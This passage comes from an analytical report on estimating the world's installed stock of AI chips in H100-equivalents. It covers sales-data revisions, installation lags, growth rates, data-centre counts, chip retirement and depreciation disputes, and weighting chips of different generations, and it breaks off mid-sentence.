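Most of the increase of 5 million H100e between the January and May figures came from filling in missing data for the last quarter of 2025. For that quarter, the January data covered Nvidia's sales only to 26 October, Google's only to 2 November, and none of AMD's. The May figure of 20 million refers to the end of 2025, so it excludes chips sold in 2026. Treating the publication dates as measurement dates would understate growth, giving about 2.2-fold a year when cumulative sales tripled during 2025.

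Epoch AI also revised its estimates for earlier quarters. If January's 36% increase in the TPUs' estimated computing power applies to the whole TPU series, it added about 0.7 million H100e to cumulative sales up to September 2025. The later cut to Amazon's Trainium2 figures removed about 0.6 million, so the two changes almost cancelled out in the world total. But Google's share rose and Amazon's fell, even though neither company's actual chip sales had changed.

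Measuring real growth requires totals for two dates from the same edition of the data, or from editions with the same corrections. Epoch AI's January table adds up to 6.9 million H100e by the end of 2024 and 16.5 million by September 2025. The Amazon correction lowers these totals to 6.7 million and 16.0 million. The corrected September figure matches the 16 million that Epoch AI gave in May, so the remaining 4 million of the end-2025 total must be sales from the last quarter.

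Epoch AI updated the sales database again on 24 November 2026. Suppliers sold about 9.2 million H100e in the first nine months of 2025. If they sold 2.5 times as much in the same months of 2026, in line with Epoch AI's recent growth estimate, cumulative sales were about 43 million H100e by the end of September 2026. Slower growth would put the total closer to 40 million. These figures are projections from 2025 data, so the database is a better source for a precise current total.

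### From chips sold to chips running

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, vendors such as Nvidia record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. The assembler then builds the server and delivers it to the data centre's operator, who takes weeks or months to install it. Cumulative sales therefore include chips in assembly plants, in transit and in unfinished data centres, but not unsold chips that Nvidia holds.

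Epoch AI estimates the number of chips running at the end of 2025 from cumulative sales one or two quarters earlier. The table's figures for the two previous years use the same method, applied to the January table with the Amazon correction.

| End of year | Sold (million H100e) | Running with a one-quarter lag | Running with a two-quarter lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
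| 2024 | 6.7 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| 2025 | 20 | 16 | 12 |

If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, 20% of the computing power sold by the end of 2025 was not yet running. At the end of 2023, the share was about a third, because sales were growing faster. If cumulative sales grow by a factor of G each year, a lag of L quarters means that 1/G^(L/4) of the computing power sold so far is running. With G = 3, that is 76% for a one-quarter lag and 58% for a two-quarter lag. With G = 1.5, it is 90% for a one-quarter lag.

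The best public evidence on the lag comes from CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI. Epoch AI reports that CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to get from delivery to first revenue, and by late 2025 said it took "within weeks". Both figures count from when CoreWeave receives the hardware, so they exclude the time a server maker needs to assemble and ship it. If that takes one or two months, the total lag fell from more than a quarter to roughly one quarter. CoreWeave is only one operator, though, and companies that have to wait for electricity or new buildings could take much longer.

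Epoch AI uses similar lags elsewhere. It assumes one quarter when it works out which chips a data centre contains, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows several months between Nvidia's sales and OpenAI's use of the chips. These lags are assumptions, not separate measurements. For the Nvidia stock, Epoch AI says its three-month lag rests on "loose priors". Changing that lag to one month or six months gave totals from 3 million to 5 million H100e in early 2025, but barely changed the growth rate.

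A lag between sale and installation usually affects shares much less than totals. After the Amazon correction, Nvidia accounted for 66.8% of cumulative sales in H100e at the end of September 2025. If every supplier's chips took one quarter to install, Nvidia's share of the running stock on that date would be its share of cumulative sales at the end of June, 67.7%, and the stock would be 23% smaller than cumulative sales. With a two-quarter lag, Nvidia's share would be 68.5% and the stock would be 42% smaller.

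A lag that differed between suppliers would affect the shares more. If Nvidia's chips took one quarter to install and all other chips went straight into service, Nvidia's share of the running stock in September 2025 would be 61%, almost six points below its share of cumulative sales. That is an extreme case, but the suppliers' figures do count chips at different stages. Nvidia's sales include chips delivered to assemblers, while Amazon's Trainium2 figure may refer to chips already running.

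A company's share is also understated when its running computing power is divided by cumulative sales, which include chips that are not yet running. From the power capacity of the operating data centres that OpenAI rents, Epoch AI estimates that the company had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. That is 8.5% of all the computing power sold, but 10.6% of the running stock if chips start running one quarter after they are sold, and 14% if they start two quarters after.

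### Growth rates of sales and stock

Epoch AI has published several growth rates for AI hardware, and the headlines do not always make clear whether a rate is for sales or for the installed stock.

| Growth per year | What grew | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.3× (90% interval 2.2 to 2.5) | Installed computing power of Nvidia GPUs | 2019 to 2024 |
| 3.3× (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1) | Computing power that the main suppliers sold each quarter | Since 2022 |
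| 2.5× | Computing power that the main suppliers sold each quarter | Since 2024 |

Epoch AI presents the 3.3-fold figure as growth in the total computing capacity available, but calculated it by fitting a trend line to quarterly sales, so it measures growth in sales. If sales had always grown at a constant rate, cumulative sales would grow at the same rate and the distinction would not matter.

Growth in sales of computing power slowed after 2023. Epoch AI reported in an insight of 29 October 2026 that quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 reached the market in large numbers, and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth multiplies sales by 37.5, which averages 3.3-fold a year. The figures of 3.3 and 2.5 are therefore consistent, but the higher one includes the jump of 2023 and so overstates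 current growth.

After sales growth slows, the stock keeps growing faster than sales for a while. Suppose that cumulative sales grew by a factor G last year, and that this year's sales are g times last year's. Last year's sales were a proportion 1 − 1/G of the total at the end of that year, so cumulative sales will grow this year by:

G′ = 1 + g × (1 − 1/G)

Cumulative sales tripled in 2025. With g = 2.5, they would grow 2.7-fold in 2026, to about 53 million H100e, and 2.6-fold in 2027. Annual growth would then approach 2.5-fold. On 18 November 2026, Epoch AI reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If that figure refers to cumulative sales, it is consistent with both this pattern and the 2.5-fold growth in quarterly sales.

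The 2.3-fold rate for Nvidia's stock reflects current conditions less well because it covers six years, including some before the surge of 2023, and stops before Nvidia's Blackwell chips appeared in the data. It also leaves out in-house chips. Retirement explains little of the difference. Epoch AI still got 2.3-fold growth when it assumed an average lifespan of three or nine years instead of five.

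Applying the 3.3-fold rate to 2026 would overstate the latest year's portion of cumulative sales, at 70% instead of 60%, and so put a supplier's cumulative share too close to its latest annual share.

### Counting data centres

Analysts can also estimate the installed stock by finding data centres and working out how many chips each one contains. Epoch AI does this in its AI Data Centers explorer. Its researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, then look for permits and company statements about each one. Satellite images show when builders clear the land and finish the roofs, as well as cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. Permits for diesel generators often give the backup power capacity, which operators usually size to match the site's peak demand.

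Cooling equipment can help in estimating a data centre's power because nearly all the electricity the centre uses turns into heat. Epoch AI uses a model to estimate the capacity of each cooling unit from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. One building at Google's site in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. Epoch AI then allows for other sources of heat to estimate IT power, the electricity available to servers and network equipment.

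The next step converts power to chips:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × overhead)

The overhead covers the other parts of the server and the network equipment. It is about 1.74 for the rack version of Nvidia's B200, which is rated at 1,200 watts per chip. A site with 100 MW of IT power could run about 48,000 B200s, or 121,000 H100e. For Amazon's Trainium2, rated at 500 watts, the same formula gives 115,000 chips but only 77,000 H100e. A mistake about the type of chip can therefore change the estimate by more than half, even when the power figure is right.

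The ranking of the largest data centres therefore depends on the unit. In Epoch AI's list, Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most IT power, at 1,037 MW, but ranks third in computing power, with 818,000 H100e. Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI, has less IT power, at 946 MW, but more computing power, with 1,112,000 H100e. Applying the Trainium2 figures to New Carlisle gives about 800,000 H100e, close to the published estimate.

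The power estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause far larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings have no visible cooling fans, although each can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

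### How much of the stock the datasets cover

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its data explorer covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute in September 2026, across 86 sites. Epoch AI also maintains an older dataset of more than 500 GPU clusters and supercomputers, last updated in March 2026. An earlier version of that dataset, which Epoch AI used to estimate the installed stock of Nvidia chips, covered about 20% of Nvidia's data-centre spending.

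The explorer is the smaller dataset, but it covers more of the world's computing power, largely because it focuses on large data centres that opened in 2024 or later. A single one of these can hold hundreds of thousands of H100e. The clusters dataset tracks installations from 2019 onwards and focuses on those with at least 1,500 H100e. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because one refers to spending on Nvidia hardware up to early 2025 and the other to computing power from all suppliers in 2026.

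A count of clusters can also include the same chips twice. An operator may sell its old GPUs to a company that installs them in a new cluster, while the old cluster remains in the dataset. Epoch AI reasons that if chips stay with their first owner for three years, second-hand chips make up less than a twelfth of the total, because the stock grows about twelvefold in that time.

As of 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated the explorer's coverage at 45%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. The interval is wide enough that coverage could have changed considerably since September without a visible change in the estimate. The estimate also depends on the sales database, because Epoch AI divides the computing power at the known sites by a world total derived from chip sales. If that total is too high, the coverage estimate will be too low, and nothing in the calculation will reveal the error.

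The power figures provide a rough consistency check on the published numbers. Epoch AI lists 96 data centres with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW. Among those for which it also gives computing power, the four largest by power have about 1.1 million H100e per gigawatt. At that rate, all 96 would have about 16 million H100e, and if they make up 45% of the world's stock, the total is about 36 million. Allowing for a one-quarter lag, this fits the projection of about 43 million sold by the end of September. The 36 million estimate may be somewhat too high, because smaller sites often have older chips that provide less computing power per gigawatt.

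Data-centre counts are most useful as a minimum, because the chips at known sites exist even if sales estimates imply a smaller stock. This minimum helps most with suppliers that disclose little. For example, Epoch AI treats large Trainium data centres as a reliable lower limit on the number of Trainium chips. The counts are a weaker check on ownership estimates, because Epoch AI already uses data-centre capacity to estimate how many chips xAI owns and, in part, how many Amazon owns. Comparing those estimates with the capacity of the companies' sites would therefore not be a fully independent check.

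The known sites also don't reflect how data centres are distributed across countries. Most are in the United States, where local governments publish many permits online. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad to make its coverage more balanced, and in November 2026 it published an analysis of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. It estimates that the site has about 78,000 H100e of computing power, 7% as much as Colossus 2. Adding up the known sites by country would still overstate the American share, because researchers have found a larger proportion of the American data centres.

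## Removing retired chips from the count

Epoch AI's world total does not subtract retired chips. To subtract them, an analyst needs to know when chips leave service, but much of the published evidence is about how quickly they lose value. Writers often use "depreciation" for both retirement and loss of value.

### Four meanings of depreciation

People use the word for four different things:

| Meaning | What happens | Does the stock lose computing power? |
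| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical failure | The chip stops working | Yes |
| Withdrawal from service | The owner switches off a working chip for good | Yes, unless someone else installs it |
| Loss of market value | Buyers or renters pay less for the chip | No |
| Accounting charge | The owner records part of the purchase price as an expense | No |

*How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip with a useful life of four years, which adds $10,000 a year to its owner's reported expenses. After four years, the chip's value in the accounts is zero. But its peak rate of operations has not changed, so if it is still running, it belongs in the stock at its full H100e rating. If the chip fails after two years, it leaves the stock immediately, even though its value in the accounts was still $20,000.

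A chip's market value can also fall while it keeps running. Rajgopal notes that when computing gets cheaper quickly, a working chip can become economically obsolete because a company could now buy the same capability for much less.

### Useful lives in company accounts

Amazon (2026) lists a useful life of five to six years for servers and networking equipment in its annual report for 2025. It raised the figure from five years to six in 2024, then cut it to five for some of the equipment from January 2025. Amazon attributes the cut to faster technological development, particularly in AI (filing reproduced in Hudson Labs, *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*).

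Meta moved in the opposite direction in the same month, extending the assumed useful life of most of its servers and network equipment to 5.5 years. It had previously used four to five years, according to Hudson Labs. Meta expected the change to reduce its 2025 depreciation expense by about $2.9 billion. Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom* puts the resulting increase in Meta's 2025 earnings at $2.6 billion, out of $60.5 billion.

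The table also lists useful lives for other companies, as collected in SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). Lambda and Nebius, like CoreWeave, are cloud companies that specialise in AI.

| Company | Useful life of servers (years) |
| --- | --- |
| Amazon | 5 to 6 |
| Meta | 5.5 |
| Google | 6 |
| Microsoft | Up to 6 |
| CoreWeave | 6 |
| Lambda | 5 |
| Nebius | 4 |

Two changes to useful lives reported in 2026 do not affect accelerators. CFO Dive reports that Microsoft extended the useful life of its data-centre and office buildings from 15 to 25 years, starting with its 2027 fiscal year. CTech reports that Meta now uses a seven-year life for some servers that do not run AI.

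These figures are a poor guide to when chips leave service. They are management estimates and usually cover all of a company's servers, including those without accelerators. National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) explains that US accounting rules require each company to base the estimate on how it expects to use its own equipment, so two companies can choose different lives for the same hardware and both comply. An analyst who used these lives as retirement ages would remove identical chips from Nebius's fleet two years earlier than from CoreWeave's.

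Equipment also doesn't leave service when its useful life ends. Amazon reported servers and networking equipment with a gross value of $172.5 billion at the end of 2025, and says its gross figures include the original cost of fully depreciated assets.

A company's results can reflect both a change in useful life and an actual retirement. Amazon's cut to the useful life of some servers took no machines out of service, but its decision to retire some equipment early did. Deep Quarry, a newsletter about company filings, reports that the early retirement led to a separate charge of $920 million in the last quarter of 2024. The charge equals 0.8% of the $113.2 billion that Amazon had originally paid for the servers and networking equipment it held at the end of 2024. The retired share was probably larger, because the charge leaves out any cost that Amazon had already depreciated. The charge also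 doesn't show how many of the retired machines contained accelerators.

### Second-hand and rental prices

Second-hand prices for older accelerators have fallen sharply. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected eBay prices for two Nvidia GPUs, the V100 from 2018 and the A100 from 2020. By March 2026, the 16 GB V100 had fallen 99.4%, from $10,000 to $60, and the 40 GB A100 had fallen 84.2%, from $12,000 to $1,900. The same paper's cost comparison lists a used A100 at $5,800, probably for the version with more memory.

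Cao and colleagues also built a cluster of 128 used V100s and ran language models on it for a year. By their figures, four V100s costing $240 in total could generate about 7,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second with a small model, about a quarter of what one H100 could. The H100 cost $18,500 second-hand. The V100s had lost almost all their market value but still supplied computing power.

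The main drawback of old chips is how much electricity they use. The V100s used much more energy per token than current GPUs, and Cao and colleagues conclude that they are economical only where electricity is cheap. A low resale price can therefore signal that an owner will soon retire a chip, but the timing depends on local conditions.

Rental prices have been less predictable. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that an H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023. Prices for one-year contracts fell to a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 but had recovered to $2.35 by March 2026. In May, Epoch AI estimated that GPU rental prices had risen about 30% for the year, probably because of demand from OpenAI and Anthropic.

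The recovery continued into the autumn. *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley, 2026) reports an October 2026 interview in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier. He also expected Meta to keep using GPUs after fully depreciating them.

H100 rental prices rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, but the total computing power of the H100s already in service can only have stayed the same or fallen, so rental prices are not a direct measure of the stock. Rising rents are still useful as indirect evidence that old chips remain in use, because they give owners a reason to keep them running.

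### How often chips fail

A widely quoted failure rate of 9% a year comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. In 54 days, faulty GPUs caused 148 unplanned stoppages and faults in the GPUs' memory caused another 72. Over a year, that would be about nine stoppages per 100 GPUs. But Zeoli points out that Meta counted interruptions and most memory errors need only a restart.

Replacement records give much lower rates. Zeoli cites Delta, an American research cluster whose operators replaced six GPUs in total, an annual rate of 0.36% for its A100s and 0.82% for its H100s. Six replacements are too few for a precise rate, and the 146-day H100 record is too short to show whether failures increase as chips age.

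Cao and colleagues warn that used GPUs may fail more often. They tested theirs before installing them, rejected unsuitable ones and kept 10% more than they needed.

If sales of computing power grow by a factor g each year and a constant proportion f of the surviving chips fails each year, failures remove this proportion of cumulative sales:

f / (g − 1 + f)

With sales growing 2.5-fold a year, Delta's H100 failure rate would remove about 0.5% of cumulative sales from the count. Even a true failure rate of 9% would remove only 5.7%. Owners' decisions to retire chips are therefore likely to matter more than failures.

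### When owners withdraw working chips

*Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) reports that GPUs in Jean Zay, a supercomputer run by France's national research centre, do intensive work for five to six years, running 85 to 94% of the time. The operators then move them to lighter work for several more years. The paper therefore spreads the emissions from manufacturing the computing hardware over ten years.

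A GPU used for lighter work still counts toward the installed stock, because the stock measures peak capacity. But Jean Zay is a public research facility, and a commercial operator that could earn more by installing new chips might retire its old ones sooner.

Cloud companies have also kept some GPUs for roughly seven to nine years. According to Zeoli, Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 in September 2025, eight years after its launch, and Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, after nine years. Both companies had retired the older K80 after about seven years.

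These dates show how long the last chips of a model remained available, which is longer than the average chip's life. The cloud companies could have withdrawn most of their V100s years earlier and kept a few for remaining customers. The periods also start at a model's launch, but a cloud company may have bought some of its chips two or three years later.

Cao and colleagues put the typical time from delivery to withdrawal much shorter, at about three years, in line with warranty periods. Their second-hand price data begin only three to four years after each model's launch. The large supply of cheap V100s confirms that data centres have withdrawn many of them, but it doesn't show how many remained with their first owners.

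When a company sells a used chip, the chip leaves that company's stock but counts toward the world's installed stock once the buyer installs it. An analyst should subtract the used chips a company sells when measuring that company's share, but only chips that nobody uses again when measuring the world total. Resale can also change a country's stock without changing the world total, for example if used chips move to places with cheap electricity.

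### The dispute over economic life

Michael Burry, the investor known from *The Big Short*, is the best-known critic of long useful lives. He argues that cloud companies spread the cost of GPUs over too many years and that two to three years would be more realistic. He estimates that the companies will understate their depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028 as a result.

Chris Brightman, of the investment firm Research Affiliates, similarly concludes that AI hardware has an economic life of about three years. He bases this on the profit from an H100, which he calculates falls from $36,000 in its second year to a loss of more than $4,400 in its fourth (Tully, 2026, *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*).

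Neither argument shows that chips leave service after two or three years. Burry's $176 billion comes from assuming a shorter life, and would be the same if every chip kept running. Brightman accepts that chips physically last much longer. His fourth-year figure must also be largely a projection, because H100s only reached the market in large numbers in 2023 and he published his analysis by April 2026.

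Brightman's test also differs from the decision an owner faces. He treats a chip as obsolete when its revenue no longer covers running costs, capital costs and a share of the purchase price. But the owner has already paid for the chip and can't recover the money by switching it off. As long as revenue exceeds running costs, the owner makes money by keeping the chip on, unless they have a better use for the power or space.

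At recent prices, older GPUs appear to rent for much more than they cost to run. Zeoli estimates that an A100 rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and costs about $0.40 an hour to run. He also reports that CoreWeave signed a contract in August 2026 to rent out A100s until 2029, nine years after the model's launch.

Nvidia has responded to Burry that its customers depreciate GPUs over four to six years based on how long they use them. According to SiliconANGLE, a chip could train models in its first two years, answer users' requests in the next two, and then do work that can wait, such as processing data overnight. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has argued that better software can also extend the productive life of old hardware.

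The evidence for longer chip lives is stronger if the claim is about how long chips stay in service, but it has gaps. SiliconANGLE describes three stages but doesn't count how many chips move from one to the next, and many of the companies it covers sponsor it. Nvidia and its customers have a financial interest in long useful lives. Zeoli reports that Alphabet's head of infrastructure said its seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were fully utilised, but that doesn't show how many of the original TPUs remain.

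Companies have not published the proportion of each year's chips that is still in use. Meta has disclosed more about its chip numbers than its rivals have, but Rajgopal still had to reconstruct its fleet from public data. Until companies publish these figures, five or six years is a reasonable central assumption for the age at which chips are retired. Repeating the calculation with three years shows how much the result depends on that assumption.

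### How much retirement matters

Suppose that sales of computing power grow by a factor g each year and that owners retire every chip at age T, in years. The latest year's chips have age zero. If V is the computing power sold in the latest year, cumulative sales are:

V × (1 + 1/g + 1/g² + …)

The chips old enough to retire are those sold T or more years earlier:

V × (1/g^T + 1/g^(T+1) + …)

Each term in the second sum is a term in the first sum divided by g^T. The retired proportion of cumulative sales is therefore 1/g^T.

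| Yearly growth factor (g) | Retired after 2 years | Retired after 3 years | Retired after 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 44% | 30% | 13% |
| 2.5 | 16% | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 11% | 3.7% | 0.4% |

If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, close to the recent rate, assuming that chips last three years instead of five lowers the estimated installed stock by about 5% of cumulative sales. This is much less than the uncertainty in most of Epoch AI's sales estimates.

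Actual sales have not grown at a constant rate, so the formula needs checking against the data. Cumulative sales rose from 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2023 to 20 million at the end of 2025. Retiring every chip after two years, the shortest life in Burry's range, would therefore have removed 8% of the total by the end of 2025. If cumulative sales reach the projected 53 million by the end of 2026, a three-year life would remove only 3% by then. Including the chips missing from the early data would raise both percentages slightly.

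The assumption will matter more if growth slows. If sales grew only 1.5-fold a year from 2027, the proportion retired under a three-year life would rise to 6.5% at the end of 2027, 11% at the end of 2028 and 18% at the end of 2029, and eventually to the 30% in the table. If sales stopped growing after 2026, the proportion would reach 35% by the end of 2029.

Chips also don't all retire at the same age, and this variation increases the loss. If half of all chips last two years and half last four, the average life is three years. With 2.5-fold annual growth, owners will have retired 9.3% of cumulative sales, compared with 6.4% if every chip lasts exactly three years. Chips that retire early come from more recent years, when sales were larger, so they add more to the loss than longer-lasting chips take away.

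### Counts of chips and totals in dollars

Retirement removes a larger proportion of chips than of computing power because older chips are less powerful. If each year's average chip is p times as powerful as the previous year's, the number of chips sold grows by a factor of only g/p a year. The retired proportion of all chips is then (p/g)^T.

If computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and the average new chip improves by a factor of 1.4, the number of chips sold grows about 1.8-fold. Retiring chips after three years then removes 18% of all chips sold to date but only 6.4% of their computing power. An analyst can often ignore retirement when measuring computing power, but ignoring it when counting chips could seriously inflate the total.

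Totals in dollars are sensitive to the assumed chip life for a similar reason. Epoch AI reports that capital spending by hyperscalers has been growing about 70% a year. At that rate, assuming a three-year life removes about 20% of cumulative spending. This helps explain why the dispute over chip life matters so much to investors even though it has little effect on estimates of computing power.

### When retirement changes shares

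If every holder retires the same proportion of its chips, the total falls but the shares stay the same. Shares change when one holder's fleet is older than another's. In this example, holders A and B have each bought 400,000 H100e over four years, but B bought most of its chips recently.

| Thousand H100e | Holder A | Holder B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bought three years ago | 100 | 0 |
| Bought two years ago | 100 | 0 |
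| Bought last year | 100 | 100 |
| Bought this year | 100 | 300 |
| Cumulative purchases | 400 (50%) | 400 (50%) |
| In service with a three-year life | 300 (43%) | 400 (57%) |
| In service with a two-year life | 200 (33%) | 400 (67%) |

The two holders have equal cumulative purchases, but if chips last two years, B has twice as much computing power in service. A's fleet is unusually old for a fast-growing market. If A's purchases had grown as fast as B's, retirement would have affected both almost equally.

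An analyst can work out the largest possible effect without knowing the age of anyone's fleet. If owners have retired a proportion r of cumulative sales, a company's share S falls furthest when every retired chip was its own:

lowest possible share = (S − r) / (1 − r)

The same calculation works for sellers' shares. Nvidia accounts for about two-thirds of cumulative sales. If all the retired chips are Nvidia's, its share falls by only one percentage point with a three-year chip life, which removes 3% of the total by the end of 2026. It falls by about three points with a two-year life, which removes 8% by the end of 2025.

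Holders may also retire chips at different ages. A company that cannot buy new chips, perhaps because of export controls, will have an older fleet and a stronger reason to keep it running. Applying one retirement age to everyone would understate that company's share.

### Replacing working chips when power is scarce

An owner may replace profitable chips if its data centre has no spare electricity. Suppose old chips earn $1 an hour for each kilowatt they use, after running costs. New chips earn $3 an hour from the same power, and their purchase cost works out to $1.50 an hour. An owner with spare power would run both and earn $2.50 an hour. An owner without spare power earns $1.50 an hour by replacing the old chips or $1 by keeping them.

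Higher rental prices can make replacing old chips more profitable. If both generations earn 30% more, the old chips earn $1.30 an hour and the new ones earn $3.90, or $2.40 after their purchase cost. Replacement then gains the owner $1.10 an hour, up from $0.50. The rise in rents during 2026 is therefore evidence that owners with spare power kept their old chips, but much weaker evidence that owners without spare power did.

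Brightman argues that this pressure is already widespread. Because each generation supplies more computing power per watt and electricity is limited, he says, hyperscalers spend mainly to replace existing capacity, and only about a third of their spending goes to expansion. That can't be literally true of computing power across the whole market. If two-thirds of the roughly 13.3 million H100e sold in 2025 had replaced older chips, about 8.9 million H100e would have been retired, more than the 6.7 million sold in all earlier years combined. Brightman's split may still describe what companies must spend to stay competitive, but it can't be used as a retirement rate.

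Early replacement can still cause a large error in the estimate for a single site. Suppose a 100 MW data centre runs chips with 100,000 H100e of computing power, and its owner replaces them with new chips that provide twice as much on the same electricity. The site now has 200,000 H100e, but the owner's cumulative purchases are 300,000. If the owner scraps the old chips, cumulative purchases overstate both its own stock and the world's by 100,000 H100e. If it sells them to an operator with spare power, only the estimate of its own stock is too high.

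Estimating a site's chips from its power capacity avoids this error, because the site can't power both generations at once. The analyst still needs to know that the chips were replaced, because using the old chips' specifications would put this site at 100,000 H100e, half its actual computing power.

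## Weighting chips of different generations

A count of chips gives an A100 from 2020 the same weight as a B200, although the B200 can do eight times as many operations per second. If one company has 100,000 A100s and another has 100,000 B200s, each has half of the chips, but the first has only 11% of the computing power. Counts such as IDC's tally of accelerator cards in China have the same weakness. To add up different models fairly, an analyst multiplies the number of each by a weight, and the choice of weight can matter more than any other step.

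### How Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents

Epoch AI divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the number an H100 can do. The bit count is the length of the numbers in the calculation, and shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. Epoch AI chose 8-bit operations because it understands that developers now use them widely for inference and that the major AI companies also use them for training.

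The table applies this method to seven chips, using the manufacturers' published specifications. The B200 and B300 figures are for the versions in 72-chip racks. The Ascend 910C made up most of Huawei's sales in 2025.

| Chip | 8-bit operations (trillion per second) | H100e | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 (80 GB) | 624 | 0.32 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 1 | 3.35 |
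| H20 | 296 | 0.15 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 910C | 1,504 | 0.76 | 3.2 |
| TPUv7 | 4,614 | 2.3 | 7.4 |
| B200 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| B300 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 8.0 |

These are peak "dense" rates, meaning the chip carries out every multiplication. Nvidia's data sheets often print a rate twice as high (3,958 trillion for the H100), which applies only when half the numbers in the model are zeros in a fixed pattern. Dividing one chip's higher rate by another's dense rate wrongly doubles the first chip's weight.

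Some older chips have no 8-bit mode, so Epoch AI uses their 16-bit rate instead. The V100's matrix units, for example, do 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which is 0.06 H100e when divided by the H100's 8-bit rate. Comparing the two chips' 16-bit rates would give the V100 twice as much, 0.13 H100e. For the seven chips in the table, comparing 8-bit rates or 16-bit rates gives the same result, because each chip's 16-bit rate is exactly half its 8-bit rate.

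Epoch AI calls the measure an imperfect proxy because it relies on specifications, which can differ from real performance. One reason, according to Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking*, is that a chip with a high advertised rate of operations may spend much of its time waiting for data from memory.

### Weights from other specifications

The next table gives each chip's weight relative to an H100 on four other measures. Only the B200 and B300 can do 4-bit floating-point operations, so the 4-bit column uses the other chips' 8-bit rates, following the logic of Epoch AI's rule for chips without an 8-bit mode.

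| H100 = 1 | 8-bit operations | 4-bit operations | Memory bandwidth | Rated power | Price when new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.4 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.19 | 0.57 | 0.4 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.96 | – | 0.7 |
| TPUv7 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 | – | 0.4 |
| B200 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| B300 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The power column leaves out the TPUv7 and the 910C because neither has a firm official figure. The price column is rougher than the others. It compares each chip's price with $28,500 for an H100, the middle of Epoch AI's range for 2024. The H20's price, about $12,000, comes from press reports, and the 910C's is the average for Huawei's two 2025 models.

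Even a single chip model can have two ratings. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the B200 at 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which matches the rating of the version used in eight-chip servers. Nvidia rates the rack version at 10,000 trillion.

The B300's price is inferred from another Epoch AI series, which gives the rack version of the B300 2.33 times the performance per dollar of the H100 and H200 in the last quarter of 2025, and the rack version of the B200 1.76 times. The B300's advantage over the B200 probably doesn't come from 8-bit operations, because the two chips have the same 8-bit rate and the B300 is unlikely to be cheaper. It does fit a measure that multiplies operations by bit width. At 4 bits, the B300 scores 60,000 on this measure, 1.5 times the B200's 40,000. The B300 would then cost about 13% more than the B200, which is plausible. If this is right,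 Epoch AI counts a B300 as 3.8 H100s when it measures performance per dollar but as 2.5 H100s in its totals of computing power, so analysts shouldn't mix the two series.

Memory bandwidth works well as a weight only for chips with the same basic design. Most accelerators keep a model in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits next to the processor. Some chips, such as those of the American company Groq, keep it in memory on the processor itself. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that a Groq chip has no HBM bandwidth but can move 150 terabytes per second internally, far more than a B200. If chips were weighted by HBM bandwidth, a fleet of Groq chips would therefore have a share of zero.

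### Why the H20 can be worth 0.15 or 1.2 of an H100

To keep the H20 within US export limits on processing performance, Nvidia cut its rate of operations to 0.15 times that of the H100 (296 versus 1,979 trillion operations per second). But it gave the H20 faster memory, with 1.19 times the H100's bandwidth (4.0 versus 3.35 TB/s).

Which ratio better reflects a chip's practical value depends on the work. To generate each token, a chip has to read the active parts of the model and the stored context of the conversation from memory. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* estimates that a chip handling only a few requests at once does one or two operations for each byte it reads. It could do hundreds in the time it takes to read that byte, so its speed depends almost entirely on how fast it can read memory. When it handles many requests together, it can read each part of the model once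 and use it for all of them, so it does more operations per byte.

A simple model makes the effect clear. A chip's speed can't exceed its peak rate of operations, or its bandwidth multiplied by the operations it does per byte:

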